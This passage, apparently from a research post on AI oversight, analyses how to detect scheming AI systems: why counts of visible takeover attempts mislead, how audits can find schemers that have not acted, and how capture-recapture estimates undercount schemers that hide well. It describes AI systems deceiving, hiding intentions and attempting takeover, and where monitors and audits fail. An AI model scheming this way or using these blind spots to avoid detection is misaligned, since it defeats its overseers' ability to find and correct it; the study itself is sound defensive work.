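| Visible attempts a month | 2.17 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Share by middling schemers | 17% | 35% | 58% | 77% |

The typical visible attempt now becomes more skilful, as titotal expects, but the number of visible attempts still falls by 86 percent, which would reassure someone who watched only the number. The argument that people would notice escalation therefore works only if they assess how skilful each attempt was and if schemers vary in ability.

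An alignment researcher in the forum debate gave another reason to expect escalation. AI systems still fail at some tasks as they take on longer and more important ones, so it would be strange if they always hid their intentions perfectly. The researcher expected many failures of growing size, and thought that if things went badly, it would be because people had explained each one away. But a schemer, like Carlsmith's spy, can hide just by doing its job, which weakens the argument.

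Somebody else replied that learning from these failures might not be enough. Developers can improve their monitoring after each one, but they can't really test it until an AI can actually take over, because that situation is hard to fake, and they can't repeat the test if the monitoring fails.

Early warnings may also be easy to dismiss. One commenter expected the first demonstrations to be ambiguous to outsiders, because a single research organisation would report that a system too weak to take over would do something dangerous in a position it might never reach, and only some people would believe the report. The small deceptions that Shah considered almost certain would be even easier to explain away.

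### Looking for schemers that have not acted

Investigators can learn more from the skill shown in an incident than from the number of incidents, because one well-planned attempt is much stronger evidence of a hidden group of schemers than dozens of clumsy ones. In the original example, a crude schemer produces a visible attempt about once every 11 months, while a capable one does so about once every 5,000 months, or more than 400 years. If people catch one capable schemer in a year of watching, the best single guess is that about 400 exist. One event can't support a precise estimate, but with fewer than about 20 capable schemers, the chance of catching any in a year would be under 5 percent.

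We can partly judge a system's skill by how well it chose its moment, how close it came to success, and what it did to cover its tracks. How people found the attempt also matters, because a routine alarm that caught it would probably catch others like it. If they found it by luck, as when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents after an alert about something else, there may be others that nobody has found.

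Developers can also audit systems that haven't done anything wrong, for example by staging opportunities to misbehave, searching old records, or looking for hidden goals in a model's internal workings. Suppose an audit detects 10 percent of crude schemers and 10 percent of capable ones. It would find about two crude schemers and eight capable ones, the same proportions as in the whole population, and would almost certainly find at least one capable schemer. Waiting a year for visible attempts would reveal a capable schemer only 17 percent of the time.

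A schemer that hides well from monitoring will probably hide well from auditors too. But even if the audit detected only 1 percent of capable schemers, it would have a 55 percent chance of finding at least one. False alarms might be a bigger problem. If developers audited 10,000 systems and the audit flagged 1 percent of the innocent ones, it would produce about 99 false alarms alongside ten real finds, so developers would need another way to check each flagged system.

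### Estimating how many schemers everyone has missed

Two independent detectors can also provide an estimate of how many schemers both have missed. Suppose one detector finds 30 schemers, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all schemers, its 20 finds imply a total of 50. The two lists contain 38 different schemers, so about 12 are missing from both. In general, with n₁ and n₂ finds and m in common, the estimated total is

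$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) credits the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. People have since applied it to many other searches, including the search for faults in large software (*Inferring the size of the causal universe*, 2018). Software faults are a good comparison for scheming models because a single fault, like a single model, can appear in thousands of copies and still count once.

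The detectors' owners have to compare their lists of suspected schemers, not just the totals. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for two inspectors when nobody knows which defects both of them found. It treats the overlap, when it is known, as information that should make estimates more precise. A company and an outside auditor that each published only a number of suspected schemers would lose that information.

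The formula assumes that every schemer is equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total if some hide better than others. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) explains that this happens even when the two samples are independent, as long as individuals that are easy to catch once are also easy to catch again. Both detectors find the same easy cases, so their lists overlap heavily, making the detectors look more thorough than they are.

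Suppose there are 100 schemers, 20 crude and 80 capable, and each of two detectors finds 90 percent of the crude ones and 20 percent of the capable ones. Each detector finds 34 on average, and about 19 are on both lists, so the formula gives an estimate of about 60 schemers. If each detector finds only 5 percent of the capable ones, the estimate falls to about 30. Together the detectors would have found about 28, so people would conclude that they had missed about two schemers when they had missed about 72. Webster and Kemp also found that the widely used versions of the formula often give estimates that are too small for purely mathematical reasons, apart from any effect of schemers that hide well.

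The bias can also go in the other direction. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), assuming everyone is equally easy to find can distort the estimate in arbitrary ways. If one detector specialises in crude schemers and the other in capable ones, their lists will barely overlap. If the first finds 90 percent of the crude schemers and 5 percent of the capable ones, and the second finds 5 percent and 40 percent, the formula gives about 290.

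Sorting the detected schemers by skill would help with both problems. If each detector finds 90 percent of the crude schemers and 20 percent of the capable ones, applying the formula to each group separately gives the correct totals of 20 crude and 80 capable. But only about three capable schemers would be on both lists, so the estimate for capable schemers would be very sensitive to chance. An overlap of two would give 128, and an overlap of five would give 51. The formula would also still leave out any schemer that neither detector can find, because it would appear on neither list.
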